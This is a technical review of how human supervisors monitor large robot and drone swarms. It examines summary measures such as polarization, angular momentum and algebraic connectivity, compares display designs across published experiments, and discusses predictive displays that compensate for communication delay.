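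The ellipse cannot show whether the swarm has stretched or split. With 120 drones in a compact group on one side of the river and 80 in another on the opposite side, the standard deviation of their positions along the line joining the groups is 490 meters. A single unbroken line of drones 1.7 kilometers long would have the same standard deviation.

### Heading and rotation

Polarization measures how well the robots' headings agree. Each robot gets an arrow vᵢ of length one in its direction of travel, and polarization is the length of the average arrow:

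P = | (1/N) Σ vᵢ |

Suppose four robots have headings of 0, 0, 90 and 90 degrees. Their arrows are (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), which average to (0.5, 0.5). The length of this average arrow is the swarm's polarization, √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. A single flock with headings scattered widely around 45 degrees can have the same polarization, so a supervisor cannot tell from polarization alone that half of the robots are heading in another direction.

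Random headings give an average score of about 0.06 for 200 robots but 0.28 for ten, so a low score means less in a small group.

Group angular momentum measures rotation about the centroid. Let rᵢ be an arrow of length one pointing from the centroid to robot i:

M = | (1/N) Σ rᵢ × vᵢ |

On a flat map, the cross product rᵢ × vᵢ is the sine of the angle between the two arrows. It is +1 for a robot circling counterclockwise, −1 for one circling clockwise, and 0 for one moving straight toward or away from the center. A ring that rotates in one direction therefore has an angular momentum of 1 and a polarization of 0.

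If half of the ring circles the other way, the positive and negative terms cancel and M falls to zero. *Analyzing Collective Motion with Machine Learning and Topology* (Bhaskar, Manhart and colleagues, 2019) detects such double rings by also computing an absolute version of M, which drops the minus signs before averaging. *Generating self-organizing collective behavior using separation dynamics from experimental data* (2012) takes a similar approach.

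The absolute version also helps with a more dangerous case, a swarm splitting in two. Suppose the robots lie along one line and the two halves move directly apart. P is zero because the headings cancel, and M is zero because every robot is moving straight away from the centroid. A disordered cloud also scores close to zero on both. But the average size of the sines is zero in the splitting swarm and about 0.64 in the disordered cloud, where the angles are random.

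| Motion of a large swarm | Polarization | Angular momentum | Absolute version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock traveling one way | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Ring, one direction | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring, both directions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Disordered cloud | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Halves moving apart on one line | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are ideal values for evenly arranged groups. A swarm whose two halves were moving toward each other would also score zero on all three, so the display would need to track whether the spread was growing or shrinking. Change over time matters for aligned groups too. *Delay Induced Swarm Pattern Bifurcations in Mixed Reality Experiments* (2020) compared a swarm traveling straight with a bunched swarm whose members all turned together. Both had a polarization near 1, but the acceleration of the center of mass was low only for the swarm traveling straight, and the paper used this to tell them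 apart.

### Connectivity

Unlike these measures, algebraic connectivity uses the radio links between robots. To compute it, a program builds an adjacency matrix A, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and a degree matrix D, with each robot's number of links on the diagonal. The Laplacian matrix is L = D − A, and algebraic connectivity, written λ₂, is its second-smallest eigenvalue.

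Another way to compute λ₂ shows why it detects a split. Each robot gets a number, and the numbers must add up to zero and their squares to one. Each link then contributes the square of the difference between the numbers at its two ends. λ₂ is the smallest total these contributions can have, over all such choices of numbers. If the swarm has split, the robots on one side can share a positive number and those on the other a negative one. No link joins different numbers, so the total, and therefore λ₂, is zero.

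Four drones linked in a chain have a λ₂ of 0.59. Cutting any link lowers it to 0, linking the two ends to make a loop raises it to 2, and linking every pair raises it to 4. *Failure-Tolerant Connectivity Maintenance for Robot Swarms* (2019) defines λ₂ as the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. This matches the usual definition while the swarm is connected, but a display using it could never show the zero that indicates a split.

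λ₂ does not indicate how serious a split is, because it is zero whether one drone or 80 are cut off from the rest. Low values are also hard to interpret, because an intact chain of 200 drones has a λ₂ of only 0.0002. A supervisor would also need the number and sizes of the separate groups.

### Turning the numbers into a named pattern

*Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups* (Couzin, Krause and colleagues, 2002) used polarization and angular momentum to distinguish the patterns in its model. A separate check identified groups that had fragmented, and these were excluded from the analysis. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of collective motion, but the supervisor of the drones cannot discard a split swarm, so a display that uses these two measures also needs to check for fragmentation.

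Naming a pattern also requires cutoffs. Brown and Goodrich (2014), in *Limited Bandwidth Recognition of Collective Behaviors in Bio-Inspired Swarms*, called a group a flock if P was above 0.75 and M below 0.25, and a ring, or torus, if M was above 0.75 and P below 0.25. They chose the cutoffs by judgment and relaxed them for Couzin's model because its patterns form less cleanly.

Real groups often fall between the cutoffs. Tunstrøm, Katz and colleagues (2013), in *Collective States, Multistability and Transitional Behavior in Schooling Fish*, filmed schools of 30 to 300 golden shiners in a shallow tank for 56 minutes at a time. Even with looser cutoffs of 0.65 and 0.35, the schools spent between 31% and 44% of the time in no named state. A display that always names a pattern would have been wrong during that time, so it needs a label for "changing". Tunstrøm and colleagues also note that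 the two measures omit density, speed and distance from the tank wall. A swarm choosing a base would need another number, the share of robots favoring each site.

Combining measures can identify a swarm's pattern much more accurately. Bhaskar and colleagues ran 2,500 simulations of 200 agents and had software sort them into groups by how each measure changed over time. The software grouped 63% of the runs correctly using polarization alone and 80% using only the average distance to the nearest neighbor. With both of these and the two rotation measures, it grouped 97% correctly. The main patterns in this model all had low polarization, so the simulations were a poor test of that measure.

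Bhaskar and colleagues also tried a method that needs no list of expected patterns. It draws a disc around each agent, gradually enlarges the discs, and counts the separate pieces and holes they form at each size. Using these counts, computed from positions alone, they matched 99.8% of the runs to the right pattern. The method takes more computing, but it detects separate pieces and holes, which an ellipse cannot show.

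### Is the collective state what people perceive?

In *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, Brown and colleagues base their claim that people fundamentally perceive a swarm's collective state, such as a flock or ring, on a model in which each agent moves at constant speed s and can change only its heading θ:

ẋ = s cos θ,  ẏ = s sin θ,  θ̇ = k (desired heading − θ)

The dots mean rates of change, and k sets how sharply the agent turns. The desired heading is the direction of the sum of the repel, align and attract vectors. With only the align rule switched on, the turning equation becomes approximately:

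θ̇ᵢ = k/(nᵢ + 1) Σ (θⱼ − θᵢ)

The sum runs over the nᵢ neighbors of agent i. Each agent turns toward its neighbors' headings, and if the network of neighbors is connected, all the headings converge. This makes the flock an attractor. The other two rules hold the flock together and prevent collisions. An earlier analysis showed that the ring is also an attractor.

Brown and colleagues reason that if people can manage a swarm through its attractors, useful swarm models should have stable, recognizable patterns. A person should also be able to switch a swarm from one pattern to another, identify the pattern without seeing every agent, and adjust a pattern without destroying it.

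The equations above support the first implication, and the simulations with an idealized operator support the second. In those simulations, pulling some agents toward a point worked well for turning a flock into a ring. The same method could turn a ring into a flock, but the flock stretched and usually became a ring again once the command stopped. Commanding headings instead produced a flock that lasted.

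The main evidence on adjusting a pattern is an experiment in which 33 people steered four simulated flocks, seeing one at a time. Each flock had its own drifting target heading, and a participant was credited with managing a flock if its heading stayed within 5 degrees of the target for at least half of the scenario. Brown and colleagues predicted the results with a version of fan-out that adds the time needed to observe a swarm:

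fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + observation time) + 1

In the easiest condition, a flock could be left alone for about 19 seconds and needed 5.5 seconds of attention, which predicts a fan-out of 4.5 flocks. Participants managed 2.9 on average. In the hardest condition, the model predicted one flock and participants managed 0.5. The model ranked the conditions roughly correctly but overestimated how many flocks people could manage.

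Brown and colleagues acknowledge that finding all four things their claim implies does not prove the claim, because those things could be true for other reasons. For example, a flock would be an attractor even if nobody looked at it. The researchers also state that they never directly measured how people perceived a swarm.

The four-flock experiment has a further weakness as evidence about perception. People in pilot tests took too long to judge a flock's heading, so the interface computed an estimate and drew it as a line with an uncertainty range. Because participants could succeed by steering that line, the result is good evidence that people can work with a summary of a flock, but much weaker evidence that they can perceive a flock as a unit without help. Seiffert's experiments with moving dots address that question more directly.

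The second invariant is a trade-off between span, the number of agents a person observes or influences, and persistence, how long the person does so. To estimate a flock's heading within 5 degrees, the software needed 0.2 seconds of reports from 20 agents, or 7.2 seconds from two. With a tenth of the agents it needed 36 times as long, probably because successive reports from the same two agents repeat much of the same information. Participants also had to work harder with small samples. In two conditions with similar performance, they rated the workload higher when they saw two agents and influenced 40 than when they saw 20 and influenced 70, even though the targets drifted less when they saw two.

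### Recognizing a pattern from a few robots

Brown and Goodrich tested the third implication with a classifier, a program that assigns a swarm to one of several known patterns. It used only the turning rate and number of neighbors of a few sampled agents, so the agents did not need to know their own positions. In simulated groups of 200, an agent in a flock had 47 neighbors on average, compared with 19 in a ring. Agents in the ring also turned steadily, while those in the flock had an average turning rate of zero. Once a pattern had settled, the classifier was highly accurate even with data from only one agent.

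The program did very poorly five seconds into a run, when many groups formed a long, flock-like shape that then changed into a ring. It was also less accurate in Couzin's model, where the ring has no large hole and it mistook most flocks for rings when it had few samples.

It matters which robots report, as well as how many. *Classifying Swarm Behavior via Compressive Subspace Learning* (Berger, Seversky and Brown, 2016) tested a classifier on swarms that were just settling into a flock or a ring. The classifier was right 85% of the time with ten agents chosen at random, but about 60% of the time with only the agents visible to an observer outside the swarm, mostly those near the edge. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The paper's own method, which compares the sampled velocities with typical flow patterns learned for each behavior, was right 87% of the time with the random agents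 and between 73% and 78% with the visible ones. It also worked on the recordings of golden shiners, though less well while a school was changing.

The drones whose data reaches the control room over a poor link are likely to resemble the edge sample more than the random one. A classifier trained on whole swarms can probably also miss a split. When a flock splits in two, the drones in each group still fly straight with many neighbors, so each sampled drone looks like a member of a single flock.

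### Computing the numbers inside the swarm

A central station can calculate all these measures if every robot reports to it. The robots can also calculate many of the measures together by consensus, in which each robot repeatedly adjusts its own estimate toward its neighbors' estimates. Suppose three drones in a chain are 0, 300 and 900 meters from the launch site. In each round, every drone adds a third of the difference between its estimate and each neighbor's. The estimates become 100, 400 and 700, then 200, 400 and 600, and continue toward the true average of 400.

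The same procedure can average squared positions for the ellipse or heading arrows for the polarization. Once the drones have the centroid, each can compute its own rotation term, and they can average those too. Any drone can then report for the whole swarm. The centroid, ellipse, polarization, angular momentum and connectivity take eight numbers in total. At Walker's 16 bits per number, that is 128 bits, a hundredth of the size of a full update from 200 drones.

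Freeman, Yang and Lynch (2006), in *Distributed estimation and control of swarm formation statistics*, designed estimators of this kind that keep working as links change and robots join or leave. Liu, Ridgley and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Healing Distributed Swarm Formation Control Using Image Moments*, had 50 real robots estimate and control the shape of their whole formation while nearly half of their messages were lost. Each robot had data on its own position and heading, which a drone without satellite navigation might lack.

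Connectivity is harder to compute this way. *Decentralized Connectivity Maintenance for Multi-robot Systems Under Motion and Sensing Uncertainties* (2021) describes the usual method, power iteration, in which robots gradually improve their estimates by exchanging them only with the robots they are linked to. According to *Decentralized Connectivity-Preserving Deployment of Large-Scale Robot Swarms* (2018), lost messages make the result inaccurate, and slow convergence limits the method to small teams. *A Complete Set of Connectivity-aware Local Topology Manipulation Operations for Robot Swarms* (2022) adds that the method is very sensitive to noise. The estimate is therefore likely to be least accurate when links are failing, which is when the supervisor most needs it.

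After a complete split, each side can average only among its own members. A drone across the river would report a centroid on its own side and a connectivity above zero, because its network no longer includes the other drones. Counting the drones would reveal the error. If one drone starts with 1 and all the others with 0, the average over a whole swarm of 200 is 1/200. If the drones repeat the count after splitting into groups of 120 and 80, the average is 1/120 or 1/80 in the group that has the drone starting with 1, and zero in the other.

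## Should the display show every robot or a summary?

A summary of eight numbers takes about a hundredth of the bandwidth of a full update from 200 drones, but this helps only if a supervisor can work from the summary. Walker tested this in two experiments where people saw a simulated swarm of 256 robots through four different displays.

### Four displays and what they cost

The full display draws every robot at its position, pointing in its direction of travel. That takes three numbers per robot, or 768 per update, and Walker's simulator sent 60 updates a second.

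The ellipse display replaces the individual robots with a red ellipse around the whole swarm, a yellow ellipse around its middle half, and a green cross at its center. If the yellow ellipse is off-center, the swarm is denser on one side. Walker counts 34 numbers per update: two coordinates for each of the eight points that define each ellipse, and two for the cross. An ellipse on a flat map needs only five numbers, so 12 would be enough.

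The cross marks the midpoint between the swarm's extreme coordinates, not the robots' average position, so one straggler can shift it much more. If the easternmost of 200 drones flies another kilometer east, the cross moves 500 meters, while the average position moves only five.

The other two displays show a few robots, called leaders, and hide the rest. Boundary leaders are the robots, eight at most, that define the smallest ellipse around the swarm. Their positions take up to 16 numbers. Spread leaders are scattered through the swarm so that nearly every robot is a leader or has a direct link to one. Depending on the network, there can be from one to 128 of them, which takes two to 256 numbers. Walker counts only the leaders' positions, although he expected these displays to help people judge heading. Sending headings as well would raise the total for eight boundary leaders to 24 numbers.

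These savings apply only to the link with the supervisor. The robots still have to exchange messages among themselves to choose leaders or fit an ellipse.

An earlier experiment that Walker describes suggested that a summary could be enough. People searching for targets with a swarm of 40 robots found as many when the display showed the swarm's average position and an ellipse as when it showed every robot. They found significantly fewer when the display updated only one robot's position each second.

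### Predicting where the swarm will end up

In Walker's prediction study, 26 people watched the swarm rendezvous, flock or disperse for 30 seconds at a time. They used a touch screen to outline where they expected the swarm to be at the end, and could redraw the outline as often as they liked. Each person completed 24 trials, two for each combination of behavior and display.

Walker scored each outline by dividing the area it shared with the swarm's final outline by the total area the two covered together:

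accuracy = area of overlap / area of both outlines combined

This is a strict measure. An outline the same size as the true one that overlaps only half of it scores 33%.

Accuracy averaged 50.5% with the full display, 51.2% with the ellipses, 45.5% with boundary leaders and 46.9% with spread leaders. The first two did not differ significantly, and both were significantly better than either set of leaders. *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016), the published study, reported the same conclusion. People could therefore predict the swarm's final outline as well from the ellipses' 34 numbers as from the full display's 768.

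The swarm's behavior affected accuracy much more than the display did. Accuracy averaged 65.8% for dispersion, 43.1% for rendezvous and 40.0% for flocking. Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring. Walker points out that people can't trace an outline perfectly with a finger, and that the same error lowers the score more when the swarm covers a small area. The scores therefore don't show that a dispersing swarm is easier to predict, especially since rendezvous was the easiest behavior to recognize in his earlier experiment.

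Earlier predictions are more useful, so Walker also analyzed the outlines that people drew in the first 15 seconds. Accuracy for flocking fell to 25.4%. The displays no longer differed overall, but some differences remained within individual behaviors. For rendezvous, early predictions were more accurate with the ellipses (37.5%) than with spread leaders (31.7%). For dispersion, accuracy was 66.3% with the full display and about five points lower with both leader displays.

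These differences are small and probably less certain than the statistics suggest. Walker's tests treat about 1,650 drawings from 624 trials as separate observations, even though many were one person's successive attempts at the same trial. The near tie between the full display and the ellipses is easier to trust, because their averages differed by less than one percentage point.

The ellipse and boundary-leader displays share much of their data, because the software computes the outer ellipse from the leaders' positions. An interface that receives those positions could draw the ellipse without using more bandwidth. Walker's participants predicted less accurately than with the ellipse display when they saw only the leaders' dots and had to imagine the outline as the dots moved. The ellipse display also had an inner ellipse and a cross, so the outline may not account for the whole improvement.

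### Steering the swarm to a goal

Walker's control study tested whether people could also steer a swarm with these displays. Another 21 people guided a flock of 256 robots to a goal 80 meters away, past 20 randomly placed rectangular obstacles. They dragged a line on the screen to set a heading, and could switch the flock to a compact mode that was slower but less likely to break up. The simulation paused three times in each trial, and at each pause participants drew the swarm's outline and average heading from what they had seen.

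| Display | Time to reach the goal | Judging the outline | Judging the heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every robot | No clear difference from ellipses or spread leaders | Best, level with ellipses | Best |
| Ellipses and center | No clear difference from every robot or spread leaders | Best, level with every robot | Level with spread leaders |
| Spread leaders | No clear difference from every robot or ellipses | Worse | Level with ellipses |
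| Boundary leaders | Slowest | Worse | Worst |

Spread leaders did better here than in the prediction study. Walker suggests that steering depends more on the swarm's location and rough shape than on its exact edge, and robots scattered through the swarm show both. Boundary leaders mark the edge but leave the middle empty, so the viewer cannot tell where most of the robots are.

The ellipse display does not show heading, so people had to infer it from the movement of the cross. They also knew the last heading they had commanded, which would have been a good guess whenever the flock was obeying. That guess would not help a supervisor whose flock is not responding, so the full display's advantage in judging heading could be larger in that case.

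More accurate estimates of the swarm's outline and heading were only weakly linked to faster steering, each accounting for about 5% of the variation in trial time. A supervisor may not need a precise picture to push the swarm in roughly the right direction and correct it along the way.

The participants' preferences only partly matched their performance. In both studies they ranked the full display first and the ellipses second, which broadly fits how well they performed with each. But in the control study they ranked spread leaders last, although they performed worst with boundary leaders. Supervisors' preferences are therefore not a reliable guide to which display works.

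Walker drew all four displays from perfect, current data. He counted how much data the full display needs but never tested people using it over a link too weak to carry it. A link with just enough capacity to update the ellipses 60 times a second could update the full display fewer than three times a second. On a poor link, the choice may be between a current summary and an outdated or incomplete picture of every robot, and the summary's advantage could then be larger than Walker found.

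### When individual robots help

In *Analysis of Human-Swarm Visualizations*, Roundtree, Manning and Adams (2018) compared five visualizations by having people identify whether a swarm was carrying out a "go to" task or an "avoid" task. People were more accurate when the visualization included individual robots.

This result is consistent with Walker's. Suppose the drones are flying toward the hospital. It may be their destination, or they may have orders to avoid it and will pass on both sides. While they are still far away, an ellipse around them moves the same way in both cases. The first sign of avoidance is a few drones at the front turning aside. A supervisor can see those turns on a display of every robot, but on the ellipse display they may appear only as a slight widening.

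Walker's two ellipses can hide a split in the swarm, just as a single ellipse can. His participants scored equally with the full display and the ellipses, but they never had to report whether the swarm had split, so the scores don't measure how well people can detect a split with either display.

### Heat maps

A heat map colors each part of the map by the number of robots there, so it can show gaps and crowded areas that an ellipse hides. Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming*, showed 100 people a 35-second video of 50 drones drawn as black dots, then a video of a heat map. Participants then chose which display they would prefer in each of seven situations.

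| Situation | Prefer individual drones | Prefer heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Larger swarm | 21 | 79 |
| Time is critical | 28 | 72 |
| Showing motion and coverage | 31 | 69 |
| Limited communication | 43 | 57 |
| Time is not critical | 43 | 57 |
| Transparency | 44 | 56 |
| Detecting errors | 74 | 26 |

The preferences were statistically significant for larger swarms, critical time, motion and coverage, and detecting errors. The heat map also scored higher for usability (36.8 against 31.9) and acceptance (34.6 against 29.7).

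Participants only watched the videos and gave opinions. Nobody had to find a faulty drone, work under time pressure or use a larger swarm. Everyone also saw the dots first, so the order of the videos may have affected the ratings. Such votes are weak evidence about performance, since Walker's participants reached the goal faster with spread leaders but ranked them below boundary leaders. The votes do show that people expect to need different displays for different jobs, and that even people who like a summary want to see individual drones when something goes wrong.

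A heat map doesn't necessarily save bandwidth. Divband Soorati and colleagues later built an interface with maps of 40 by 40 cells. Sending every cell takes 1,600 values per map, about twice as many as a full report from 200 drones. The number of values stays the same as the swarm grows, so a heat map saves bandwidth only if the swarm is very large, the software compresses the map, or the cells are coarser. If the control station makes the map from the drones' individual reports, the map simplifies the display but doesn't reduce radio traffic.

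Besides the density of drones, that interface shows the swarm's estimate of where there is a disaster, in a belief map. A confidence map shows how recently drones have checked each area. Operators can also use the confidence map to control the drones, by lowering an area's confidence to attract them or raising it to repel them.

In a follow-up with 15 computer scientists and 15 simulated drones, Divband Soorati and colleagues compared clicking on an area to explore with picking a drone and assigning it a target. The two methods produced almost equally accurate maps of the disaster, and both improved on the maps the swarm made without human help. Divband Soorati and colleagues argue that picking drones one by one takes more mental effort. That is plausible, especially for large swarms, but they report no workload measurement to support it.

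Other heat maps show where the drones should look instead of where they are. In *Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues, 2024), ten Swedish search-and-rescue professionals supervised simulated drones with and without a heat map of where a missing person was likely to be. They reported a lower workload and more trust with the heat map.

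### More detail does not always improve results

A designer might try to avoid the choice by showing both robots and summaries. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, tested several combinations with nine real robots. Eighteen people worked in pairs, using tablets that overlaid graphics on a camera view of the robots. Each pair had eight minutes to move six objects to a goal, and played four times with different information:

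- no feedback from the robots
- a label and a direction arrow on each robot
- panels at the edge of the screen with icons for robots and objects, and a log of the teammate's actions
- both the labels and the panels

People preferred the combined display and ranked it highest for the amount and quality of information and for understanding their teammate's intentions. But they ranked it below both the labels alone and the panels alone for clarity and for understanding what the robots were doing. Labels on the robots ranked first on both measures. The panels ranked first for trust and caused the least frustration, probably because people could ignore them until they needed them.

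These rankings are only suggestive. The tests show a difference among the four displays, but Patel and colleagues do not report which pairs of displays differed, so the difference could mostly reflect how bad it was to have no feedback. The number of points scored did not differ significantly, but only nine pairs of people took part, and their improvement from game to game could have hidden an effect of the display. Nine robots are also few enough to label individually, while 200 labels would cover the map.

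In *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023) varied the quality of the pictures a swarm sends back. In their simulation, 120 people directed drones over a park and judged from low-resolution images whether each object was a casualty or a decoy. The researchers had deliberately chosen images that were hard to classify. In a check beforehand, nine people classified only 64% of them correctly. One group could request a sharper image, but a drone had to fly out from its base, take the picture and return before the person could see it.

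The group with the option of sharper images reported a higher workload and more trust in the swarm, but did not correctly identify significantly more casualties. Abioye and colleagues conclude that data quality had no impact on success, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion because the sharper images came with a delay and an extra task. The images may have helped participants with individual decisions while leaving less time for others. Time was short, as participants classified an average of 11.5 of the 20 targets in the 16 minutes they had.

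People trusted the swarm more when they could get better pictures, but they did not perform measurably better. This is a concern because a detailed display of every drone may likewise make a supervisor feel safer without improving their decisions.

### The task decides what a display can leave out

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from differences in their tasks. A display can leave out anything that doesn't affect the judgment the supervisor has to make.

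| What the supervisor has to judge | What the display has to keep | What it can probably leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Where the swarm is and how far it extends | Center and outline | Individual robots |
| Which way the swarm is going | Group heading and how well the robots agree on it | Most individual headings |
| Whether it is approaching a place or avoiding it | Movement of the robots near that place | Robots farther away |
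| Whether it has searched an area | Time since a robot last visited each part | Current position of every robot |
| Whether one robot has failed | That robot's position and status | Details of healthy robots |

Walker's experiments directly support the first row. The right-hand entries in the other rows are inferences, because none of these studies tested the effect of removing exactly those details.

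Walker found that the full display worked better for heading than an ellipse, but the ellipse had no arrow, so the result does not show that people need to see every robot's heading. An arrow for the average heading would add only one number to the ellipse display, and participants in Brown and colleagues' four-flock experiment used a line of this kind to steer. Polarization would add a second number, showing how closely the robots' headings agree. Walker's result is therefore a reason to try a better summary before rejecting summaries altogether.

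Purpose and faults are harder to summarize because they may be evident in only a few robots. If one of 200 drones stops, the average speed falls by half a percent. A larger swarm makes the summary steadier but each unusual robot harder to find in it. Roundtree and colleagues compared individual and abstract displays for a different task, choosing which site the swarm should use as a base.

The supervisor of the drones must make all these judgments at different times. On the way to the hospital district, an outline of the swarm and an arrow may be enough. During the search, the supervisor needs to know which streets the drones have covered. When a drone stops reporting, its last position matters more than the shape of the swarm.

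### Moving between levels of detail

A display can meet these changing needs by showing a summary and letting the supervisor see the detail behind any part of it. Divband Soorati and colleagues suggest keeping the heat map as the main display and adding individual drones as a diagnostic tool. Abioye and colleagues distinguish micro-level transparency, which shows each drone's state and intentions, from macro-level transparency, which combines this information to support decisions about the whole swarm. A supervisor could use the macro level most of the time and the micro level when something needs explaining.

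Two papers on one tablet interface show how zooming might work. The map in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) shows all 20 robots. Active robots are dark blue, trapped ones yellow and deactivated ones light blue, so exceptions stand out without a label on every robot. The user can zoom in on a few robots but cannot select one, because tapping a single robot in a crowd is difficult. Instead, the user can swipe to push all the robots near the finger, or tap a map cell to mark it as dangerous so that the robots avoid it.

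In the study, 31 people used the interface to guide simulated robots to a target while avoiding three kinds of hazard: scattered, moving and spreading. More than half of the robots reached the target in nearly 67% of the tasks, and more than half stayed active in nearly 94%. People brought the robots closest to the target when the hazards moved, and lost the fewest robots when the hazards were scattered. The system as a whole performed well, but the robots could search for the target and avoid marked cells by themselves. The study didn't compare the interface with another display, so it's not possible to tell how much the view of individual robots contributed.

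The companion paper, *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), measured what participants knew by pausing the task and questioning them. Perception and projection, the first and third levels of situation awareness, were most related to performance. Although participants saw 20 separate robots, the most useful performance measure for studying their awareness was a group measure, the distance of the active robots' center from the target. Including deactivated robots would make the center lag behind the robots still moving.

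Unlike a fixed display, a zoomable one requires the supervisor to know when to zoom. If an ellipse hides the split at the river, the supervisor sees no reason to look more closely. The summary therefore needs to mark exceptions automatically, such as with a second outline when the swarm divides or a colored dot for a robot that has stopped. These additions use little bandwidth. At four numbers per drone, reporting ten unusual drones takes 40 numbers, compared with 800 for all 200.

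Requests for detail also take time. Abioye's participants had to wait for a drone to fetch each sharper picture. A control station that keeps the latest individual reports can open a closer view at once, but those reports use the bandwidth that the summary was meant to save. A station that receives only summaries has to request more detail from the swarm, and the reply may arrive after the situation has changed. As a compromise, the swarm could send the summary often and the individual reports slowly in the background, with the age of each report marked on the closer view. None of these experiments compared such a display with a fixed summary or a fixed view of every robot, so it is unknown whether supervisors would switch between the summary and the closer view at the right moments.

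## How can a display show what the swarm will do next?

Reports from a distant swarm reach its supervisor late, and the swarm keeps moving while they arrive and while the next command travels back. People do not predict this movement well without help. In Walker's prediction study, their forecasts were rough even with perfect, current data. A predictive display helps by drawing an estimate of the swarm's future state beside or in place of its last reported state.

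### What delay and a narrow link do to the picture

Suppose the 200 rescue drones fly at 10 meters a second and their reports take 10 seconds to reach the control room. Every drone is then 100 meters farther along than the map shows. If a command takes 10 seconds to reach the drones, they fly another 100 meters before they turn. To turn them at the river, the supervisor has to give the order when the map shows them 200 meters short of it. If the map still shows no turn after 15 seconds, the supervisor may conclude that the command never arrived and send it again.

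A low-bandwidth link distorts the swarm's shape on the map as well as its position. If the link carries 20 reports a second, updating all 200 drones takes 10 seconds. The map then shows some drones where they are now and others where they were up to 10 seconds ago, so a compact swarm can look 100 meters longer than it is. During a turn, the map mixes old and new headings, so a flock turning together may look as if it is breaking apart.

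In *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues tested three levels of bandwidth with 25 people and 30 simulated robots. Participants clicked on points for the robots to head toward. They had ten minutes to find six colored targets and identify which region of the map each was in.

- At the low level, one robot reported at a time and then passed its turn to a random neighbor. Robots with many neighbors reported often, and some did not report at all. The screen kept the latest 21 reports.
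- At the medium level, the robots pooled their data. The screen showed their average position, an ellipse for their spread, and a number for how much their headings varied. Up to four robots could send an update every half second, so a group that had broken away could still report.
- At the high level, every robot reported every half second.

People did worse only at the low level, as in the 40-robot experiment that Walker describes, which is probably the same experiment. The paper gives statistical tests only for connectivity and the number of commands, but *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues* (Nunnally, Walker and colleagues, 2012) reports the same pattern for the search task.

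Participants also gave fewer commands at the low level. Nunnally and colleagues think participants were waiting for enough robots to report before deciding. At the medium level, participants could see from a single number whether the robots had agreed on a heading, which is hard to judge from one robot at a time.

### From the last report to the next command

Pooling the data makes the picture smaller, but does not make it any newer. To correct for delay, a predictive display goes through three steps:

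1. It takes each robot's last reported position, heading and speed, and the age of that report.
2. It checks whether any command is still on its way, and when that command will reach the swarm.
3. It moves each robot forward to the moment when a command given now would take effect, and draws the robot there.

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, built a simple predictive display for a communication link with a 10-second delay in each direction. It drew a lighter shadow ahead of each robot, where the robot would be if it kept moving straight at its constant speed of 0.5 meters a second. When no command was in transit, the shadow was 20 seconds ahead of the reported position. Ten seconds accounted for the age of the report, and ten for the time a new command would take to arrive.

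If a command was already on its way, the forecast stopped at the moment the robots would receive it.

| Time since the last command | How far the forecast runs past the last report | The moment it shows |
|---|---|---|
| No command on its way | 20 seconds | 10 seconds from now |
| 3 seconds | 17 seconds | 7 seconds from now |
| 10 seconds | 10 seconds | Now |
| 15 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 seconds ago |

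The shadows therefore show where the robots will be when they start to obey the command, but not what they will do next. A fuller display would also forecast how they respond to the command.

### A test with 40 robots

In Walker and colleagues' experiment, 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around an open 100-by-100-meter area containing 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once from within 4 meters, so the swarm had to stay together. Each participant completed one mission without delay, one with the delay, and one with the delay and the predictive display, in random order.

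| | No delay | Delay | Delay and predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Coverage of target-rich regions, in square meters a second | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Average algebraic connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The delay significantly reduced the number of targets found (p = 0.021) and the coverage (p = 0.007). With the predictive display, neither differed significantly from the mission without delay (p = 0.467 for targets, p = 0.196 for coverage). Walker and colleagues conclude that the display removed the harm done by the delay.

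The tests cannot show that much, because an experiment with 21 people can easily miss a moderate difference, so a non-significant result does not mean that two conditions are equal. Coverage with the display was still 16% lower than in missions without delay. Going by the averages, the display recovered about two thirds of the lost targets and about half of the lost coverage. The paper also reports no direct test of delayed missions with the display against those without it, which is the comparison that matters most to someone deciding whether to install one. The display probably helped, but by how much is uncertain.

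### Where straight lines go wrong

The experiment added a random error to each robot's reading of the commanded heading, to imitate cheap robots that can measure their own orientation only roughly. The errors were so large that more than a third of the robots would have started out over 60 degrees off course. Every two seconds, each robot changed its heading to the average of its own and its neighbors' headings, until the headings of the connected robots matched.

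Suppose two robots start side by side with orders to go north. One sets off 60 degrees to the left of north and the other 60 degrees to the right, both at 0.5 meters a second. Each covers 10 meters in 20 seconds, so straight-line extrapolation puts them this far apart:

2 × 10 × sin 60° ≈ 17 meters

But suppose they agree on a heading after two seconds, when they are 1.7 meters apart, and then travel north together. After 20 seconds they are still 1.7 meters apart and have moved 9.5 meters north. The display would have forecast a split that never happened and only 5 meters of northward progress, about half the true distance.

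This error is largest just after a command takes effect, when the supervisor most wants to know whether it worked. A supervisor who believes the forecast may send a correction, which scatters the headings again. Once the robots agree on a heading, they move in a straight line and the forecast becomes accurate, which probably explains why such a simple method could help.

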